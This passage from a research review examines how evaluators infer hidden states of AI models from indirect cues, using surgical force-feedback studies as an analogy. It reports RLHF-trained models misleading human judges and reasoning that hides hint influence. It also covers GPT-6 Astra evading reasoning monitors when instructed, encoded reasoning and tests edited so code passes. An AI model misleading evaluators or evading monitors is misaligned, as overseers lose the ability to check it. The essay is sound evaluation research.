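These averages may be too high. The studies had about 14 participants each, and small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking. Bergholz and colleagues calculate that it would take 9,627 unpublished studies with no effect to make the overall result non-significant. But the average benefit would be halved if there were about as many unpublished studies as published ones, of similar size and with no effect.

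Portolés Díez and colleagues tested the endometriosis surgeons' claim with tomatoes. They heated each tomato briefly until its skin peeled somewhat like diseased tissue, and participants used one robot arm to lift the skin while they cut it free with a laser on the other. With force feedback, participants put significantly less force on the tissue, had fewer collisions, and got into fewer situations that the researchers classed as potentially dangerous. But participants watched a flat picture on a monitor, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that a good three-dimensional view makes touch unnecessary.

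Both sides may be right about different tasks. When force visibly stretches tissue, a surgeon can learn to judge the force by sight. If a lump below the surface has no effect on the picture, even the most experienced surgeon can't learn to detect it from the picture, just as an observer can't learn about a variable that never affects a sensor. The surgeon may be able to make the lump detectable by prodding the tissue and watching how it dents, much as an evaluator can choose revealing inputs.

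### What practice carries over

In *Task Dynamics of Prior Training Influence Visual Force Estimation Ability During Teleoperation*, Chua, Jarc and colleagues (2020) examined how people learn to estimate force by sight. They recruited 33 people with little or no experience of surgical robots and analysed the results of 30. Participants had to pull on a piece of red silicone until the force matched a target. The silicone stretched, and a computer made it look paler as the force rose, to imitate tissue losing blood.

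One group practised by hand with forceps, another used a robot whose controls pushed back with roughly the measured force, and a third used the same robot without feeling any force. Everyone made 30 attempts at each of five target forces between 1.5 and 5.5 newtons, and saw their error after each attempt. Their errors fell over about the first ten attempts at each target and then levelled off.

All three groups then did the task on the robot without force feedback and no longer saw their errors. The targets now ranged from 0.75 to 7.5 newtons. Every group pulled too hard at low targets and not hard enough at high ones. The error was close to zero at about 3 newtons, near the average practice target of 3.5. Participants may have drifted towards the middle of the range they had practised, or they may have misjudged the position of their own arms.

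The groups differed little within the practised range, but at 6.5 and 7.5 newtons the group that had practised by hand fell significantly further short of the target force than both robot groups. The two robot groups performed similarly, even though only one had felt the force in practice. Chua and colleagues suspect that people who practised by hand had learned the wrong distances, because the robot's instrument moved half as far as the operator's hand, whereas forceps move the same distance as the hand.

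Next, participants used the robot to press a probe into a disc of the same silicone, a task none of them had practised. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. On a score combining error and time, the group that had practised by hand did better at 1 and 3 newtons than the group that had felt force through the robot. Chua and colleagues suggest that practice by hand let people draw on everyday experience of squeezing soft objects. But the group that had practised without feeling any force also did better at 1 newton than the group that had felt it through the robot. They may have learned to read the colour more closely, which would have helped because the colour followed the same formula in both tasks.

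Touch during practice had one other apparent benefit. Silicone stiffens as it stretches, and the two groups that had felt this reproduced it more closely when they pulled. The experiment had no group without practice, so it can't show how much of the skill carried over to pressing. But it suggests that people who will work with limited cues should practise under the same limits, even if richer information is available in training.

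### Preference and performance

Operators' opinions of a cue are a poor guide to whether it improves their work. In an experiment by Graves and colleagues, 16 pairs of people each controlled two humanoid robots that had to lift a crate together and turn it over. All operators saw video. In some rounds they also felt a vibration on the finger corresponding to the robot finger making contact, heard a musical note identifying that finger, or both. All 32 operators ranked vibration above sound, and 18 ranked vibration alone as the most effective of the four conditions.

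Graves and colleagues detected no difference between the conditions in completion time, failures or workload. Their experiment could have missed a fairly large effect, because completion times had to differ by about 45% for it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Practice had a much clearer effect. Over the session, it roughly halved the time pairs needed for the harder manoeuvre. Graves and colleagues also cite two earlier cases. In one, 87% of 30 operators preferred to feel the vibrations of the robot's tool, but their workload didn't change. In the other, sounds altered operators' workload and stress without affecting the task's outcome.

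In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026) used wristbands to signal events instead of imitating touch. One wristband squeezed when the robot's grip on an object was firm enough, and another vibrated when the object was about to slip or break. In a simulated task, 20 people held a slippery container with one gripper and filled it with fragile cubes using the other. They preferred the wristbands to coloured warnings on the screen and to no feedback, and rated their awareness of the situation higher with the wristbands than with pressure on their fingertips.

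Participants broke 7.4 cubes on average with the wristbands and 10.7 without feedback. They dropped 3.4 containers with the wristbands and 5.8 with fingertip pressure. These differences were in the same direction as the ratings, but no pairwise difference in performance between feedback conditions, including these, remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims "superior performance". In a simpler one-handed task with twelve people, fingertip pressure ranked first, although no kind of feedback significantly changed how many cubes people moved, dropped or broke.

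People's confidence may also not match their performance. In the needle experiment, participants took about equally long with all four displays, which Prattichizzo and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were equally confident with each. If so, they were as confident with the bar on the screen as with the handle, although they were much less accurate with the bar. But nobody asked the participants how confident they felt, and equal times are weak evidence of equal confidence.

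Operators can also rely too much on the absence of a warning. While choosing their signals, Huang and colleagues tried using air pressure to warn that a cube was about to break. The pressure probably arrived slightly late, and one participant described waiting for a pulse while the cubes broke without it. An evaluator who relies on an automatic monitor to flag bad behaviour can make the same mistake if the monitor misses some of it.

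### When a substitute cue is reliable

These studies suggest three conditions for trusting a substitute cue: the cue must have a stable link to the hidden state, the person using it must have practiced with the true value shown, and new cases must resemble the practice cases. Evaluators of AI systems can only partly meet each condition.

For a small movement, the force added to tissue is its stiffness multiplied by the distance moved. The silicone that Chua and colleagues used had a stiffness of between 59 and 313 newtons per metre, depending on how the robot pulled or pressed it and how far. One more millimetre could therefore add between 0.06 and 0.31 newtons. An operator who assumes the lowest stiffness when the silicone is at its stiffest will underestimate the added force by a factor of about five. People can learn how movement relates to force if the relation stays the same from one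 day to the next.

For a language model, training determines the link between a cue and the internal state, and more training can change it. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it describes itself as fairly sure. A later version might use the same phrase just as often but be right only 70% of the time, and the evaluator would see no change in the wording. A developer may release several versions in a year, so this link could change repeatedly. A surgeon also meets tissue of unexpected stiffness, but the laws of mechanics stay the same from one operation to the next.

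People can correct how they interpret a cue when they practice with feedback on the true value. Chua's participants saw their errors after each of 150 attempts. Surgeons at work seldom see a force in newtons, but torn tissue and broken sutures at least show them their worst mistakes. An evaluator can get similar feedback on questions with an answer key and on code they can run.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is sandbagging or has a hidden goal usually has no known right answer to learn from. Systems with planted faults come closest to providing one, because the researchers who planted the fault can tell evaluators afterwards whether they were right. This works only if a planted fault produces the same cues as one that arises by accident. The results on touch also suggest that evaluators who practise with readings of a model's internals might do no better, once they have only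 transcripts, than evaluators who practised on transcripts and saw the right answers. None of these studies tested this on evaluators.

Similarity between practice and use also mattered in the silicone experiment, where the group that had practised by hand did worst beyond the forces it had practised. It matters in much the same way in the bounds that Bellot and colleagues derived for predicting agents. An evaluator who has learned to read one family of models faces this problem with every model from another developer, and perhaps with the next model from the same one. Surgeons can usually tell whether they are handling bowel or muscle, but an evaluator can't see from outside how much a model's internals differ from its predecessor's.

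### Where the comparison fails

The bowel turns pale when a grasper interrupts its blood supply, and nobody has trained it to look healthy. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of their outputs, so training can favour whatever looks right to those people. If someone bred animals for thousands of generations and kept only those whose organs looked healthy to surgeons, an organ's colour might eventually reveal little about its blood supply. Tissue in the same physical condition also behaves the same way in an exercise as in an operation, whereas a model with evaluation awareness may behave differently when it is tested.

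Force has a unit, and engineers can build a sensor for it. Knowledge of a particular fact or the ability to do a particular task is also fairly easy to define, but nobody has an instrument that measures a model's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a complete record of behaviour fits many different goals. An evaluator who wants to practise judging goals with the correct answer shown may therefore find that nobody can supply it.

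A vibrating glove or a bar on a screen can substitute for an operator's sense of touch because a sensor has already measured the contact, or because a simulation has calculated it exactly, as in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. A black-box evaluator has no such measurement and is more like a surgeon who judges force from the picture alone, so the success of sensory substitution is easy to misapply to black-box evaluation. Evaluators often use written reasoning in place of internal access, but it comes from the model under test, not from a separate instrument. The glove's success better supports giving evaluators measurements from inside a model, perhaps without the weights themselves, provided that researchers have checked what those measurements mean.

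In some respects the evaluator is better placed than the surgeon. A surgeon has one patient and can't pull until something tears to learn how much force that takes. An evaluator can run the same model thousands of times, push it until it fails and start again with a fresh copy. In a properly isolated test, a failure harms nobody. Evaluators can therefore collect far more examples of which cues accompany failures, as long as the failures are of kinds they can recognise.

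## Experiments on people and models judging outputs

An evaluator who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it reads. Researchers can measure how well people do this by asking them to judge answers to questions with known answers, without showing them the answer key. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, so they could compare people's confidence in an answer with both its accuracy and the model's confidence.

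The two main experiments had 301 participants, native English speakers living in the United States. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, every answer came with the model's default explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a few words. Developers have since replaced all three with much stronger models.

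For the multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave the letter it chose, divided by the total probability it gave all four letters. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave "true" as its confidence. Participants did not see these confidence values.

### The calibration and discrimination gaps

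To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted answers into bins by confidence. For each bin, they calculated the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of right answers. For example, a bin with an average confidence of 90% and 60% right answers has a difference of 0.3. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers, to get the calibration error. The *calibration gap* is the error for people's confidence minus the error for the model's.

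Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The *discrimination gap* is how far people's score falls below the model's.

| Model | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Gap | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people | Gap |
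|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.160 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.137 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.024 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.188 |

People did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5, they rated the right answer higher in about 59% of pairs, while the model's own probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75%. The model's probabilities therefore contained information that people could not get from its explanations.

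The calibration gap was much less consistent, and for GPT-4o mini it was small. This is partly because the measure ignores whether confidence is too high or too low. GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident, while people were more often overconfident, but their errors were similar in size.

The choice of questions may explain some of the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini answered 63% of the selected questions correctly, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000. A participant who correctly assumed the model's usual accuracy would therefore have looked overconfident. But this can't explain the discrimination gap, because overestimating the model in general raises the ratings of right and wrong answers alike.

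Most participants also had little knowledge of their own. After rating a multiple-choice answer, they gave their own answer, which matched the model's in 82% of cases. When the two differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not discriminate significantly better (0.600 against 0.579 for GPT-3.5). This leaves open how real experts would do, since a physicist could check the steps of a physics explanation instead of judging how convincing it sounds.

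### Length and stated certainty

In the second experiment, 179 of the participants read responses in which the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34.

Stated certainty strongly affected people's confidence in all three models. People also trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average score at this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favoured there being no difference. Length was not a reliable cue in this experiment, so people would have done best to ignore it.

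Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations shallowly. They cite a similar result in which readers found longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive than shorter ones containing the same information.

A well-argued case can also persuade people of a wrong answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people taking a quiz towards right or wrong answers. Claude was more persuasive in both directions, although most people still avoided the wrong answers. Because Claude was trying to persuade people in this experiment, ordinary answers may have less effect.

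### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Because people respond to stated certainty, Steyvers and colleagues examined what would happen if a model's stated certainty matched its internal confidence. Under their rule, GPT-3.5 would write that it was not sure when its confidence was 65% or less, somewhat sure between 65% and 75%, and sure above 75%.

They simulated this rule with the ratings they already had. Different participants had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit the rule, which should have been about a third of the total.

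Both gaps narrowed. People's calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM 2, and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o mini. Their discrimination scores rose to 0.694, 0.652 and 0.689 respectively, but were still well below the models' own scores.

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings. But the benefit doesn't depend on those exact thresholds. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.649 and calibration error was 0.203, both still better than with the default explanations. Another 81 people, who read explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less certain, produced similar results.

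However, participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They were better at recognising when to doubt the model but didn't know what to answer instead. The improvement could still help an evaluator deciding which answers to send to an expert.

The same experiment shows why an evaluator who sees only outputs can't rely on this fix. The researchers had told the model how certain to sound regardless of its confidence, so in about two thirds of the ratings the wording did not fit the rule. Participants could not know this, and the wording still influenced them. An evaluator who reads "I am sure" can't tell whether the model wrote it because the probability was high or because it always writes that.

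With an answer key, the evaluator can check whether answers marked "sure" are right more often than those marked "not sure". If they are, the wording tracks accuracy on those questions, but it may not reflect the model's internal confidence or track accuracy on other kinds of question.

Recent studies checking models' confidence against answer keys have given mixed results. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found GPT-5 comparatively well calibrated on clinical questions, with confidence slightly below its accuracy, while the other models it tested were overconfident. Adding signs of uncertainty to the questions did not meaningfully lower any model's confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on the narrow task of guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either had no useful relation to whether the guess was right or tended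 to be higher when the guess was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and consistently between models, so high confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

Neither result measures how people judge newer models' explanations, so neither shows whether the gaps found with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 have shrunk.

### Training on human approval

Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training is one reason explanations sound more certain than they should. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, which may include convincing wrong answers.

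Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. The first model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained one version of it with a reward model built from ratings of such arguments, and another with a reward model built from the general preferences of chatbot users. The second model wrote programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

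Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could consult the story, the students could run the programs, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training |
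|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. In the first case, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-option judgement, which is worse than chance. They had not become careless, since the readers used the full three minutes on outputs from both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

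Training removed some of the cues that people used to catch mistakes. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other when arguing for a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote, whereas earlier ones had typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier program.

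Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would do this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. On the story task, they found that the reward model was not given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not recognise a correct one. The model in training was given only about the first tenth of an average story. When they had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it classed 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer, so the model could rarely learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

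Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences using a newer model, had it reason in writing before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to chance (50%).

They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original effect, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, did not recur. The newer model or the written reasoning must therefore also have made a difference. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain a model on the programming task, where the setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

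According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. This is reasonable for busy evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model was given so little of the story. The error rates are still real measurements of people judging these particular models. They are good evidence that training can make errors persuasive when the judge can't check the facts, but weak evidence of how often this happens when a model can also earn approval by being right. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and note that commercial systems optimised for user feedback have already had incentives to mislead those users.

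### Models as judges

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so developers often use one model to grade another. Mahran cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which a benchmark score changed when a different model judged the same responses. Another, by Norman and colleagues, found that a judge that ranked near the top on one benchmark could rank far down on another.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. They had nine judges grade 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. They used the multiple-choice answers, which had a key, to measure how accurate the models were and how similar their mistakes were. The judges then marked the free answers right or wrong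 without seeing the key.

Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so Goel and colleagues had to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions with four options. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 49% of questions and both choose the same wrong option on another 3% (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), so they agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, but an evaluator without those probabilities can calculate a version of it from the chosen answers, as in this example.

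Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, because a weak model makes many mistakes that a strong judge would not. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and generally higher for smaller judges.

In one case, a large model from the Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had apparently ranked them in the wrong order. Both acceptance rates were also far above the multiple-choice accuracy, although the two formats aren't strictly comparable.

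Judges may still give higher scores to models similar to themselves when those models come from another developer. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across developers. The study is correlational. To show that similarity itself causes the higher scores, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues regard as an open problem.

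Model judges also respond to some of the cues that mislead people. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which model judges favoured long answers and answers in certain positions. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models reconsidered their own answers after a user objected. They gave in more often when the objection contained more reasoning, whether or not it was correct, and casually assertive objections were especially persuasive. The models were still less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, so their judgement had some value.

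### Checking the judges

An evaluator can measure a judge's errors by including answers already known to be right or wrong. Suppose the judge approves a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If a share p of the model's answers is right, the judge will approve

A = ps + (1 − p)f,

and the evaluator can recover the true share from p = (A − f)/(s − f).

Suppose a judge approves 90% of a model's correct answers (s = 0.9) and 30% of its wrong ones (f = 0.3). If the judge approves 60% of all the answers, the model is right 50% of the time. Training might then raise f to 0.48, about the increase Wen and colleagues measured for programs. If the judge still approves 60% of the answers, the model is right only 29% of the time, but an evaluator using the old value of f would still estimate 50%. The answers of known correctness used to measure s and f should therefore come from the model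 under test, and the evaluator has to collect new ones after each round of training.

The correction also needs a fair number of answers already known to be right or wrong. If the judge approves 30 of 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for f runs from about 21% to 39%. The model's accuracy could then be from 41% to 57%, even if the evaluator knows A and s exactly.

Known faults can also show that a judge is rewarding something other than what the evaluator wants. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) introduced faults into texts and had models rewrite them with or without feedback from a user. The larger model corrected an average of 96.9% of the faults with feedback and 77.1% without it, yet model judges consistently preferred the rewrites it made without feedback. Those rewrites may have been better in other respects, but a developer relying only on the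 judges' preference would have chosen the version that left more faults uncorrected.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each approve 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, a majority vote approves 97% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. Requiring all three to approve would cut the 22% to 3%, but would also reject 27% of right answers. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than a single judge.

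Goel and colleagues had small models label examples and used the labels to train larger models, in 12 pairings on 15 tasks. The larger models improved more when their mistakes had differed more from those of the small ones. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The small models presumably supplied knowledge that the larger ones lacked. This experiment tested training rather than judging, but a judge with different knowledge might catch errors in the same way.

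Better ways to check an output can help more than another opinion. Wen and colleagues had a full set of tests for the programs in their study, averaging 34 per problem, which people had written without a time limit. These tests caught errors that the evaluators' own few tests had missed.

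## Experiments on what models say about themselves

An evaluator can also ask a language model to explain an answer, predict what it would do in some situation, or state how sure it is. But even a true self-report is evidence of an internal state only if the report would have been different had the state been different. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model learned that description in training and could repeat it without any access to its own design.

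Lindsey also sets aside reports that a model could have worked out by reading its own earlier outputs. These reports may be accurate, but they add little for an evaluator who has the same outputs.

Researchers have tested three kinds of self-report: the reasoning a model writes before its answer, its answers to direct questions about itself, and its stated confidence. For each test, they need something to compare the report with, such as a change they made to the input, a record of the model's behaviour, or an internal state they set themselves.

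### Hints that change the answer

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it accurately reports what produced the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that it is often unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin's team added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. These features shifted the models' answers but never appeared in the reasoning.

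Young's own experiment follows a method that Chen and colleagues used in 2025. The model answers a multiple-choice question first without a hint, then with one that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Young counts the hint as influential only if the model changes its answer to the one in the hint. Another model reads the reasoning in only those cases and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the reasoning does so.

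Young asked 498 questions of 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Across five kinds of written hint, the models changed 10,276 answers to match the hint. The table compares some of the results with those of Chen and colleagues. The last column comes from a second method, which searched for telltale words first and used a panel of models only where it found none.

| Model | Study | Faithfulness rate, one model as judge | Faithfulness rate, word search first |
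|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The two results for DeepSeek-R1 don't show that the model improved. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime.

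The judging method also affects the results a great deal. The word search counted any mention of the hint, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. For hints about a professor's opinion, the word search gave 97% and the judge gave 54%. Presumably the reasoning often mentioned the professor and then argued for the same option on other grounds.

According to the judge, models acknowledged 79% of influential hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of those that claimed the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. In a different setting, however, Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, the models' reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Evaluators looking for misconduct therefore can't rely on models to disclose it.

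These rates determine what an evaluator can conclude from reasoning that mentions no hint. Suppose hints change half of a model's answers, and the model never mentions a hint that made no difference. If its reasoning acknowledges 25% of the influential hints, an answer whose reasoning mentions no hint still has a 43% chance of depending on one. If it acknowledges 90%, the chance falls to 9%. If it acknowledges only 2%, the chance is 49.5%, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from reading the reasoning.

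An evaluator who sees only a model's final answers misses many more cases of outside influence than one who also sees its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Reading only the answers would therefore have revealed about a third of the cases, compared with 88% for reading the reasoning as well.

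Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that took an illogical shortcut to an answer and presented it as valid. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded its own work in a separate conversation, it flagged a step as illogical in all 13 answers where people had confirmed such a shortcut. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also wrongly flagged 40 other answers out of 69 in total, so it may have been flagging steps too readily.

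### Reasoning that is incomplete but useful

An evaluator looking for misbehaviour doesn't need a complete account of how the model reached its answer. If a model writes that it will edit the tests so that its code passes, the evaluator has caught the misbehaviour, even if the reasoning misstates why the model did it. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning can be informative for monitoring without matching the model's computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that matters. The usefulness of reasoning for detecting misbehaviour is called its *monitorability*.

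Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured a related kind of usefulness. They had a model make a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain it. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a patient who differed in one or two respects. It made this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

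(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations addressed to users.

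Mayne and colleagues found, however, that 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five of the predictors they used. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

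There is less public evidence about catching misbehaviour itself. Gizmodo reports OpenAI's own account that monitoring its models' written reasoning has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. Several OpenAI researchers also co-wrote a 2025 paper that described such monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

The main argument for expecting monitoring of a model's written reasoning to work is that difficult tasks require intermediate steps in the text. Most people can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, so they write down intermediate results that anyone can read. Similarly, a model that can't plan a long piece of sabotage within the computation for a single token has to put parts of the plan into its text. Hint experiments test a much easier task, because copying a letter from the prompt requires no intermediate steps. Low faithfulness rates on hints therefore don't show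 that a model could hide a long calculation. The argument assumes that the text is readable, but Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which models encoded reasoning in text whose meaning a human reader would not recognise.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This inference fits the argument about difficult tasks, but it rests on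 not having found hidden reasoning, and the overview does not compare easy and hard tasks.

Developers could also weaken the argument by changing how models compute. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass intermediate results through the same parts of the network repeatedly before writing a token. A model that can complete more steps internally needs to write out its steps on fewer tasks. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models no longer had to write their reasoning in a form people could read.

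### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might know things about itself that an outsider could not learn from its behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for this *privileged access*. They trained Llama 70B to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, to predict Llama's replies from the same data. Llama's predictions were correct 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o's were correct 31.8% of the time. Because both models had trained on the same data, Binder and colleagues concluded that Llama had drawn on something internal.

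The advantage was limited to simple tasks. Models were no better than outsiders at predicting their own *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and they failed to predict features of long replies. These behaviors are closer to what an evaluator would want to ask about.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models on more realistic questions. They measured how often the models misbehaved or made mistakes under various conditions, then asked the models to predict those rates. In one test, each model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, for different academic subjects. The table shows how well different sources predicted which conditions had higher rates. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would mean no relation.

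| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer to the same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
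| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

In one study, models' answers about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general. The leading models tested, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were better than smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves. For harmful behaviours, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

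Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether each model had distinctive behaviour to know about. On tests of factual ability, the models had almost none, because they found the same subjects difficult. But on tests of whether agents followed a company's policies, up to 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Direct self-reports still had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.08 with behaviour on the two tests of this kind. Other models' behaviour was also a poor guide on these tests, so an evaluator would have to measure the model directly.

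Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the retrained model's predictions partly described the model before retraining.

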